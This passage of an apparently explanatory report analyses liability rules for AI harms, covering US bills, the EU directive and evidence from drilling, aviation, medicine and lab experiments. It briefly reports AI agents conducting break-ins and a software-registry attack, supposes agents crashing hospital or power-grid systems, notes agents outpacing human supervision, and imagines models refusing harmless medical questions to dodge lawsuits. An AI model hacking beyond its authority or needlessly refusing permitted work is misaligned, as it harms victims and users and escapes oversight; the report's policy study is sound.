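A victim who alleges careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. In the testing example, she could point to the model that the $40 million programme of tests and repairs would have produced. She would have more trouble if nobody yet knew how to make such a model safer. The bill waives this requirement for a manifestly unreasonable design.

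Courts might apply the same requirement to strict liability, because the bill uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" in both places. The strict rule would then give developers little reason to look for new precautions. Without that requirement, the rule would be closer to what Weil recommends. The bill's lack of a development-risk defence for the strict rule also favours victims.

Under the bill, deployers would face less liability than developers. A deployer that used a system as its developer intended would normally not be liable. It would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. This arrangement resembles developer liability in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, under which the doctor stops checking the AI system's advice. State law could still require deployers to be careful, since the bill overrides state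 law only where the two conflict.

If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, a deployer such as a travel agency would have to pay in its place. The agency could then try to recover the money from the developer, but a bankrupt developer would have little to give. This gives the agency a reason to prefer developers that can pay for accidents.

The U.S. Senate bill would also prohibit developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. The EU directive protects only the victim's claim, whereas the bill's rule could also invalidate the $30,000 cap between the developer and the software firm. The rule could affect existing contracts. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

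Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on 1 October 2026, after several AI companies disclosed break-ins by their agents. MeriTalk reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The bill had not passed by early November.

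Under the proposed wording, "had reason to know", a victim could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested whether its agent could hack. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by never testing for this.

The bill would make both groups criminally as well as civilly liable, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison can influence the managers of a firm that is too poor to pay damages, but prosecutors may struggle to prove intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm warned senators that existing hacking laws assume a human perpetrator, and that he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

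Hawley's speeches suggest a stricter rule than his bill contains. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he describes the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". But under the bill's test for developers, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, even if its AI agent crashed a hospital's computers.

The table shows how the guesthouse owner would fare under each rule, wherever it applied.

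| Law or bill | Who may have to pay | Condition | Could she claim for her server and bookings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of the agent and the model | The product was defective | No, because she used them for business |
| California AB 316 | Anyone liable under existing law | Unchanged, except that autonomy is no excuse | Only if existing law gives her a claim |
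| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Mainly the developer | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Yes, if she proves one of these |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | The developer or the operator | Missing safeguards or reckless damage | Only if the crash counts as hacking |

A summary of the draft *AI AGENT Act* from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) lists duties an agent would owe its user, including ordinary care and a real-time record of its actions. These duties would not protect the guesthouse owner, who is not the user, although the record might help her prove what happened. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat presented another draft on 7 October that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers.

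### The case for relying on liability

Hawley told senators that developers would train their agents more carefully if they expected to pay for the damage. This is the argument of the economic models, and it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm that knows the system. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI* similarly presents the AI LEAD Act as a way to stop companies from rushing products to market.

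Ohm argued that state law can hold AI firms responsible even before Congress acts, because judges have long applied general principles to unfamiliar technologies. A court judgment is also enforceable, unlike a voluntary promise. In September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

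Some in the industry may accept a form of liability. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. The framework could cost OpenAI money, but it would also bind competitors that might otherwise save money by taking less care.

### The case against

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) warned that the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the 2026 hearing, several Republican senators feared falling behind China. Liability raises costs, but outsiders already bear some of those costs as harms. The objection is stronger for products that also benefit outsiders, such as the launch that a strictly liable developer would cancel without a subsidy.

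Whether liability would put American AI companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones depends on where they compete. The AI LEAD Act would apply to foreign developers that offer their products in the United States and would require them to name an agent there to receive legal papers. American firms would therefore not be at a formal disadvantage at home, although a judgment may be harder to enforce against a company whose assets are in China. In other countries, foreign rivals might face weaker rules.

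Critics also complain that the required level of care is unclear. The Hawley–Murphy bill requires "reasonable safeguards" but, on the available description, leaves courts to decide what is reasonable. Developers may spend too much on safeguards because they fear a harsh court, or too little because they hope for a lenient one. Strict liability avoids the question of what is reasonable, unless the victim must first prove a defect that raises the same question.

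Liability can give developers a reason to take precautions before harm occurs, although critics are right that compensation comes too late. A developer that expects to lose a lawsuit in 2032 has a reason to run tests in 2027. That reason is weaker if the developer's managers expect to have left by 2032, or if the company may no longer exist.

Liability is weakest for the largest harms, and none of the main texts in the table requires a developer to hold enough assets or insurance to cover a catastrophe. The EU directive allows countries to compensate victims when the liable firm is insolvent, preferably without public money. A compensation fund would help the victims, but it would not restore the firm's reason to prevent the harm unless riskier firms had to pay more into it.

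### When a chatbot gives bad advice

Shavell's four factors help separate harms suited to liability from those that call for rules in advance. They can be applied, for example, to a chatbot that tells a customer to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

One argument for liability is that the firms behind the chatbot probably know more about its errors than a regulator does. They can read its conversations, measure how often it is wrong and see which questions cause trouble. A regulator could require a general test, but could not list every answer that might be dangerous.

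A large developer can usually pay for one patient's injury, and so can many deployers. But if a chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 50,000 people before anyone notices, a small deployer might go bankrupt. A rule that also makes the developer pay would be more useful in that case.

A seriously injured patient has good reason to sue, and a saved conversation may show what the chatbot recommended. Someone who loses $300 over a refund will rarely hire a lawyer, so group lawsuits or action by a consumer agency would put more pressure on the firm over such losses than individual claims could.

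Requiring approval for every chatbot would impose costs on thousands of businesses, including those whose chatbots never hurt anyone. Lawsuits are also expensive, but mainly after an accident. Together, the four factors favour liability for serious injuries from bad advice, supported by basic safety rules and public enforcement where individual losses are small.

### When an agent attacks infrastructure

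Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional power network's computers. The developer still knows more about its model than the authorities do, but its advantage is smaller. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the Senate hearing that agents often take too many actions too quickly for humans to supervise in detail. According to Krishnan, Painter said that companies rely on other AI systems to watch the agents. The authorities may know more than the developer about threats to the network and how a failure would spread.

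A public testing programme could improve the authorities' knowledge further. Blumenthal and Hawley have proposed one at the Department of Energy to assess risks such as loss of control over advanced AI. Officials would still depend on developers for access to the models and information about how they work.

Ability to pay is a much clearer reason to favour rules set in advance. If the blackout causes $10 billion of harm, a software firm with $50,000 can pay for 0.0005% of it. Even the $2 billion developer from the earlier examples would leave victims with four-fifths of the loss. The AI LEAD Act would make a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer, but this would hardly help if both were too small to cover the harm.

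The network's owner would have good reason to sue, but might not know whom to sue. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced the registry RubyGems to suspend new sign-ups. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. An attacker that conceals its identity can escape liability even if its owner could pay damages.

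Approving every business that runs an agent would be very expensive for a regulator. Examining the few developers whose models can attack critical infrastructure would cost far less, and preventing a single blackout could justify many years of examinations.

The four factors therefore favour control in advance for models that could cause harm on this scale. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous and would require companies to report incidents. Those reports could help victims identify whom to sue, which could make liability more effective for smaller attacks whose damages a company can afford to pay.

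Regulation and liability can also share a standard. Under both the EU directive and the AI LEAD Act, breaking a relevant safety rule helps the victim establish a defect, but a firm that follows the rule can still be sued. A regulator can then require the precautions it knows about, and a firm that can pay damages still has a reason to look for others.

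## What happened when liability changed in other industries

In the economic models, firms take more care when they expect to pay for more of the harm they cause. Researchers can test this prediction when lawmakers change who pays for harm involving some firms, patients or machines but not others. Economists call this a natural experiment, because the unaffected group shows roughly what would have happened without the change.

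### Drillers who had to prove they could pay

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner must plug it, which means sealing it so that it does not leak methane or pollute groundwater. A driller that goes bankrupt before plugging a well leaves an orphan well, which has no owner to pay for the work. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all its drillers to post a bond or an equivalent. A bond is a promise by an insurer or another third party to pay the driller's clean-up costs if the driller does not.

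Boomhower (2019) used this law in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* to measure how drillers behave when bankruptcy no longer protects them. Insurers based each driller's premium on its finances and safety record, so a driller with a poor record paid more even before any accident happened (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that each firm in the smallest fifth of Texas drillers took in less than about $27,000 a year. He puts the state's average cost of plugging an orphan well and cleaning up the site at $14,300, so two such wells could cost more than such a firm's annual revenue.

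The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each driller had to comply only at its next annual licence renewal, in a month the regulator had assigned. For the next year, some drillers had posted bonds and others had not, while all faced the same oil price, so Boomhower could compare their output. The smallest four-fifths of firms cut output by about 5% when they had to comply. Licence renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no measurable effect on output.

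The table shows the share of firms that left the industry in each year, counted from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Exits rose sharply among small firms and hardly at all among the largest. Exits then fell below their 2001 level, which suggests that some of the firms that left in 2002 would have left a year or two later anyway.

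Many small firms sold wells instead of insuring them. About 9% of smaller firms' leases changed hands in a normal year, compared with almost 16% in the year of the new rule. The increase was larger for the most productive leases, from about 4% to 13%. Most production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Pollution also fell. Firms leaving the industry together abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. The American Economic Association's account attributes that drop to small drillers, since large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

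The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on output because it compares Texas before and after the law instead of comparing firms in the same month. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower dates the change from the passage of the law, nine months before the first driller had to post a bond. Drillers may have improved their records early to get a lower premium, but the gap makes it harder to prove that the change is linked to the bonds.

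Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana to rule out a national trend. This comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts from 66% to 51% but barely changed the estimate for orphan wells. Half of the blowout records lacked a drilling permit number, so he could not reliably tell which firms had caused those blowouts.

The law also reduced pollution partly by driving firms out rather than by making them more careful. Some of those firms may have been worth keeping, since a premium has to cover the insurer's costs as well as the expected harm and can make a safe small firm unprofitable. Boomhower's evidence is fairly reassuring, because the lost production came from high-cost wells whose harm may have exceeded their benefits.

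Drillers' limited assets were probably less of a problem in Texas than elsewhere, because the state can claim an insolvent driller's assets ahead of the banks that lent to it. Without such a rule, a firm can pledge everything it owns to its lenders and leave nothing for the people it harms. A heavily indebted AI company could therefore own valuable assets and still be unable to pay damages.

In June 2026, by contrast, the US Department of the Interior announced that it would cut the bond for drilling on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000, subject to public comment (Energy Connects, *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*). If the Texas results hold for federal drilling, more small drillers will enter and taxpayers will become responsible for more of their wells.

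### Moving the hazard to a smaller firm

A large firm that cannot easily escape its debts through bankruptcy can sell a hazard to a firm that can. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined this possibility using records of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Low-earning wells are more likely to change operators, and their buyers are usually smaller than the sellers.

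These sales may have an innocent explanation. A small firm with low running costs can profitably run an aging well that a large firm would have closed, and wells sold to small firms are more likely to stay in production. However, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged an idle well five years after a sale than if it had not changed hands. The gap was about 9 points for wells that passed from a large firm to a small one, compared with wells that large firms kept.

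Sellers choose which wells to sell, so part of the gap may come from differences in the wells themselves. A large firm might sell the wells that are hardest to plug, and the buyer might leave a well open because it hopes to restart production.

Since January 2024, California has required buyers of low-producing wells to show that they can pay the full cost of cleaning them up. The think tank Carbon Tracker found that this substantially reduced sales of such wells. That is more direct evidence for the suspicion that sellers had been passing on cleanup costs, though a well that stays with a large firm may still sit unplugged for years.

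When harm takes decades to appear, firms have more time to shift liability for it. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries in which workers may fall ill long after exposure to a dangerous substance. A company that expects claims from these workers can hand the dangerous stage of production to a separate small corporation, which may have few assets or may no longer exist when the workers get sick. In a later book chapter, they describe how a change in liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to do this, and they link the change to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

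The increase in small firms is indirect evidence that large firms were trying to avoid lawsuits, but it could have other causes. The United States also created new federal regulators for workplace safety and the environment at about the same time. Higher liability can also attract new firms through ordinary competition, even if every firm can pay damages in full.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states with different rules on who pays for toxic pollution, and reaches a more cautious conclusion about small firms. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases, but this result appears only when the analysis accounts for states choosing their rule partly in response to their pollution. States with many spills have more reason to adopt a strict law, so a simple comparison would make the law look useless or even harmful. The effect varied with the size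 of the firm. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, although their number had not necessarily grown.

A large AI developer could similarly license its model to a start-up with $50,000 in the bank instead of selling a risky medical agent itself. It might do so because the start-up knows the medical market better, just as a small driller may run an old well more cheaply, or because it wants to avoid lawsuits. A court or regulator would have trouble telling which, but could make the motive matter less by requiring the start-up to show that it can pay damages.

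### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Proof that a firm can pay for accidents does not by itself give it a reason to be careful. If an insurer or a public fund covers the losses and charges every firm the same, victims receive compensation but a firm saves no money by preventing accidents.

US federal rules require petrol station owners to prove that they can pay to clean up leaks from their underground fuel tanks. Many states helped them by creating public funds, which charged much the same fee for a rusting tank as for a new one. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the mid-1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, whose premiums depended on the tank's age and type. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan with leaks in nearby states that kept their funds, and estimated that the switch reduced leaks by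 more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) explain in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* why penalties and safety rules had disappointed. Penalties after a leak do little to deter a small station that would go bankrupt, and safety rules do little if the state has too few inspectors to visit every station. An insurance requirement can address both problems, because the owner of a bad tank pays higher premiums every year and the insurer risks its own money if it fails to check the tank.

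The Michigan result comes from one state and relies on reported leaks. An owner who fears a higher premium has a reason not to report a small leak, which would make private insurance look better than it is. An AI deployer with an insured agent would have the same reason to hide small errors, and a software error may leave less evidence than a petrol leak.

### Pilots who could no longer sue the maker

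In the oil and fuel cases, lawmakers made the firm that controlled the hazard bear more of the loss. With small aircraft, Congress reduced the makers' liability and left more of the loss with owners and pilots, who also control much of the risk.

Small aircraft last for decades, and American makers could once be sued over any plane they had ever built. By the early 1990s, Cessna and Beech had stopped making small aircraft and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. This immediately applied to about 65% of the fleet.

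Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cut-off to test whether people had taken less care when they could sue the maker. This is usually hard to measure, because a new liability rule changes both the product and the way people use it. But when a Cessna turned 18, the right to sue its maker ended without any change to the aircraft itself.

A 2008 draft by Helland and Tabarrok describes how they sampled 20,000 aircraft from the roughly 210,000 on the registry between 1982 and 2003. Because accidents are rare, they took half the sample from aircraft that had been in one and then gave those aircraft less weight. Manufacturers produce a model over several years, so at any moment the old rule covered some aircraft of that model but not others. This let Helland and Tabarrok compare nearly identical machines.

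The choice of comparison made a large difference to the estimate. A rough calculation in the draft, which simply compared older aircraft with younger ones, gave a 38% fall in the probability of an accident. Tabarrok gives the published estimate as about 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

Owners retired older aircraft. Pilots flew less, especially at night, and they wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure declined notably, as one would expect if pilots' behaviour had changed rather than the aircraft. But Tabarrok attributes most of the improvement to modest changes in how much people flew and what kind of flying they did. In Shavell's model, the law reduced activity at least as clearly as it increased care on each flight.

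Tabarrok calls the law a success for both the industry and safety, and notes that pilots and owners had supported it. His conclusion is sound for the old aircraft, but the study cannot show how the law affected the design of new ones. A manufacturer building a plane in 1995 knew that it would owe nothing for an accident in 2014. That may have weakened its incentive to use durable parts, and any resulting accidents would have happened long after the study's data end.

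The result also depends on who gets hurt. A pilot already has reason to be careful because a crash could be fatal, and losing the right to sue for compensation adds another. In the booking example, the agent's mistakes hurt the guesthouse owner rather than the travel agency using it. If lawmakers exempted the developer from liability, the agency would supervise the agent more closely only if it had to pay the owner in the developer's place. If nobody had to pay her, she would bear the loss.

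*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that makers' liability could also reduce safety in the same industry by lowering sales of new planes. Nelson and Drews report that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to this increase. Owners kept flying old planes, and some bought cheaper home-built ones, which have more accidents. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet alone raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

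Their estimate depends on how much of the collapse in sales was due to lawsuits, and aircraft buyers in the early 1980s also faced a recession and very high interest rates. The mechanism is still plausible wherever new products are safer than old ones. A hospital might keep using an outdated AI system if liability made its replacement too expensive. This should matter less for AI than for aircraft, because developers replace their models within months and can withdraw old ones from their own servers, though not copies that others have downloaded.

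### Doctors whose patients could not sue

Liability can also make people too cautious. Defensive medicine is care a doctor provides mainly to avoid a lawsuit, such as a scan that is very unlikely to help the patient. The doctor gains some protection, while the patient or the insurer pays for the scan.

The effect of liability on how doctors treat patients is difficult to measure because almost every doctor faces some risk of a lawsuit. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the American military. Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their spouses and children could sue over treatment there. Everyone could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, more patients had to use civilian ones, so service members moved from doctors they could not sue to doctors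 they could.

Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from malpractice suits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They present the evidence as suggestive. Service members are mostly young and healthy, so careless treatment might do less visible damage to them than to the elderly. When family members sued a military hospital, the government paid instead of the doctor, so the threat of a lawsuit may affect doctors in private practice more.

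A 5% saving is much smaller than the waste that critics of malpractice law often describe, but it shows that liability can lead people to take precautions that protect only themselves. An AI developer could respond to lawsuits similarly by making its model refuse harmless medical questions or attach a warning to every answer. The refusals would hurt the developer little if its rivals faced the same lawsuits, and users would bear the rest of the harm.

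Frakes and Gruber could detect the waste in the military study only by comparing outcomes for thousands of similar patients with and without the right to sue, because no one could identify any single scan as unnecessary. A comparable study of AI would need records of what users did after a refusal, including those who went without help.

### Implant makers that lost their suppliers

Companies can go as far as leaving a market to avoid liability. In the 1980s, a small American company, Vitek, made jaw implants coated with a material that contained Teflon. Many of the implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Around the same time, large numbers of women with silicone breast implants sued the companies involved in making them.

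DuPont won most of its cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other large chemical companies stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, including those whose products had caused no trouble.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after lawsuits against the suppliers of plastics used in implants. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the plastics showed no significant change, since implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. The lawsuits therefore mainly reduced innovation by the implant makers who bought the plastics.

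Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost. Some of the abandoned implants might have been as dangerous as Vitek's, and the study does not compare the injuries avoided with the treatments that never appeared. It also assumes that inventors would otherwise have pursued implants and other devices at the same pace, but the scandals could have made patients and surgeons wary of implants regardless of liability.

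Congress responded in 1998 with a law that shields suppliers of raw materials for implants from most such claims. The reasoning was that DuPont could neither redesign the implant nor decide which patients should receive it. A developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position when a small firm builds a medical product on it. The developer may earn very little in fees from that firm, while the possible damages are large. If it is liable for the whole loss, it may forbid medical uses in its terms.

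The comparison with Teflon is weaker when the model itself makes the mistake. DuPont supplied an inert powder, but an AI developer can test how its model answers medical questions, watch for misuse and correct errors after release. If developers were liable only for defects in the model, as the EU directive provides in principle, they would still have a reason to do this work but would not be responsible for every product a customer builds. But DuPont left the market even after winning in court. A developer that expects to win may still refuse to supply hospitals if it cannot show early and cheaply that the defect lay elsewhere.

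### How far the findings apply to AI

People in all these industries responded to liability, but often by finding the cheapest way to avoid it. Small drillers sold their wells, pilots stayed on the ground, doctors probably ordered extra tests, and chemical companies dropped their customers. Some of these responses prevented harm, while others only shifted it elsewhere or replaced it with waste. Before making AI developers or deployers liable, a legislature would therefore want to know the cheapest way each could avoid paying.

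The Texas and Michigan results apply most directly to small deployers. A software firm with $50,000 resembles a driller that takes in $27,000 a year, because neither has much to lose from a large judgment. Texas drillers changed little while their liability was only theoretical, but they changed a great deal once they needed someone else to guarantee payment. A similar requirement for firms that sell AI agents would probably drive some of them out of the market and make others more careful, but nobody can predict the proportions from data on oil wells.

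Insurers in Texas also knew far more about their risks than insurers of AI do. Boomhower could estimate the danger of an orphan well from 24 confirmed cases of contaminated groundwater over ten years, among an average of 1,159 such wells. That gives a risk of about 0.2% per well each year, which is a minimum because some pollution goes unnoticed. No registry records how many AI agents are running or how many have caused damage, so no one can reliably calculate a comparable rate for them.

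A better count would soon be out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, and they expect conventional loss models to lag behind. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in selling a different method, but the contrast with older industries is real. Insurers have seen fuel tanks age thousands of times, whereas an AI agent that could only answer questions last year may be able to move money this year under the same name and policy.

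Changing technology also limits how far the lesson from aviation applies to AI. Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the pilots' behaviour because manufacturers could no longer influence the safety of an 18-year-old plane. Developers that run a model on their own servers can change it at any time, so exempting them from liability for older systems would remove an incentive that could still make those systems safer.

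The size of the harm matters even more. Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. By that estimate, thirteen fewer orphan wells a month would avoid about $19 million in damage a year. An insurer can guarantee sums like these, but could not guarantee the $10 billion loss in the earlier examples for each of a thousand small firms. A $1 million bond would leave those firms with almost as little reason to prevent such a loss as they had without it.

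Moving business to larger firms may also do less good in AI than it did in Texas. In Boomhower's model, a firm with many wells is safer partly because its wells fail independently, so the profitable ones can pay for the one that leaks. AI products can fail together because many rely on the same model. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and a defect in one of those models could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. If a requirement to prove ability to pay left only one large developer's customers in the market, each might be able to cover an ordinary accident, but the industry could become more exposed to a single fault.

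A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by copying the Texas timetable as well as the Texas rule. If a regulator assigned firms that sell AI agents different months to show proof of insurance, researchers could compare firms already under the requirement with those still waiting. Researchers would also need accident reports from both groups, starting well before the first deadline.

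## Experiments on care, blame and delegation

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to different rules at random and record every choice. When they study real industries, they cannot choose which firms a new law affects, and they rarely see how much care each firm takes.

### Paying to protect a stranger

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test with 180 students in Jena, Germany. Each student earned 40 tokens, worth about €6.70, by adding up numbers. In each of five rounds, she could spend one token on safety, which cut the chance of an accident in that round from 5% to 1%. An accident cost another student all of her tokens, either 30 or 50, and the victim could do nothing to prevent it. The students then played five more rounds with new partners.

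Under the negligence rule, spending the token counted as due care. A student who cared only about money would always spend it under either liability rule and never spend it without one, but the students' choices were much less extreme.

| Rule | Predicted rate of paying for safety | Actual rate | Students who almost always paid | Students who almost never paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 20% | 27% |
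| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 37% | 8% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 43% | 10% |

Liability increased care by 16 to 20 percentage points, and the small difference between the two liability rules could easily be due to chance. The increase fell short of 100 points partly because many students protected strangers even when they weren't liable. Students who described themselves as selfish paid less often than others when there was no liability, but not when there was. Liability therefore seems to have increased care mainly among students who were less likely to take it voluntarily.

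The incentive to take the precaution was also weak. Under strict liability, when the victim had 30 tokens, spending one token on the precaution saved the injurer an expected 1.2 tokens. Skipping it cost a student about three cents on average, so it is not surprising that some did.

Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, had found a difference between the two rules. Under negligence, their subjects took the required care steadily for 35 rounds, as long as the standard was at or not far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, they took too much care at first and too little by the end. These subjects could choose among many levels of care, whereas the students in Jena only had to decide whether to spend a token.

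That may explain the conflict, because a negligence standard specifies how much care to take, while people under strict liability have to work it out themselves. Negligence has this advantage only when the standard is clear, and Weil's objection to negligence is that no clear standard exists for highly capable AI systems.

### Injurers who could not pay in full

In half of the Jena sessions, the victim had 50 tokens and the injurer had at most 40, so the injurer could never pay for the whole loss. This made little difference to how often students paid for safety. Under strict liability, they did so 64% of the time, compared with 68% when they could pay in full. Under negligence, they did so 72% of the time, compared with 69% when they could pay in full.

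This result does not show that judgment-proof firms are harmless. In the experiment, safety is worthwhile for an injurer under strict liability once the injurer has 25 tokens to lose, and the students always had at least 35. They resembled a developer that cannot cover a $10 billion accident but has more than the $4 billion in assets at which testing becomes worthwhile. Shavell's theory also predicts that being judgment-proof would not affect such a firm's level of care. Giving injurers only ten tokens would have been a better test.

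*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* reports an experiment in which two firms jointly cause a harm and can spend money to reduce it. Firms that could not pay their share of the loss invested too little, as in the earlier example of the emergency shutdown system. The better way to divide the loss depended on how much each firm could pay.

Liability might also change how much people care about strangers. In the second half of the Jena experiment, students who faced no liability paid more often when the victim had more to lose, but students who faced liability did not. Angelova and colleagues suggest that liability may have crowded out concern for the victim.

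*Laws and Norms* tested this more directly by comparing strict liability, negligence and no law, with enforcement that was sometimes too weak to make obeying the law profitable. *Law and Norms*, another version of the study, reports that people gave more weight to strangers' uncompensated losses under either liability rule, even when enforcement was weak. It also reports some evidence that strict liability had the larger effect. This is better evidence than the Jena comparison, which appeared in only one half of that experiment. The finding suggests that a law might influence the managers of a start-up that could never pay a large judgment, if they would rather not hurt anyone.

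### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

The deployer's expected costs depend on how juries assign blame. Researchers have studied this with mock jurors, who read about a case and say how they would judge it. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a cancer patient whose doctor received advice on a drug dose from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version.

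Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
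| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. By 2023, these effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern stayed the same, but the protection the doctor gained by following the AI had fallen by about two-thirds. People who had used chatbots by then may have been less impressed by a computer's advice, though neither study tested that explanation.

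German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. These doctors gave a rating of about 6 to a colleague who followed the AI's advice, whether or not the dose was standard, and 5.31 to one who overruled its advice to give the standard dose. The doctors were generally more lenient than American or German laypeople.

Radiologists face a different problem, because an AI system may find something they missed. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two cases, one of them about a radiologist who overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that about 56% sided with the patient in the bleeding case when it did not mention AI. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding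 and nearly 75% when the system had found it.

When the AI, like the radiologist, had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often it wrongly cleared scans reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. A developer that publishes reliable error rates may therefore reduce its users' liability.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors divide fault among a victim, a deployer and a user, whereas the jurors in the experiments above judged only the doctor. The mock jurors first say whether the AI system itself is at fault, and then learn that they must leave it out of this division because it is not a legal person.

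Some of the jurors also learn about a rule that can make a party with at least 51% of the fault responsible for the whole loss. If the user has no money, a $100,000 loss could cost the deployer $50,000 at 50% of the fault and $100,000 at 51%. Jurors who know this might shift a little more blame onto the deployer so that the victim is paid in full, which would make the deployer's liability harder to predict.

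### Following, ignoring or avoiding the AI

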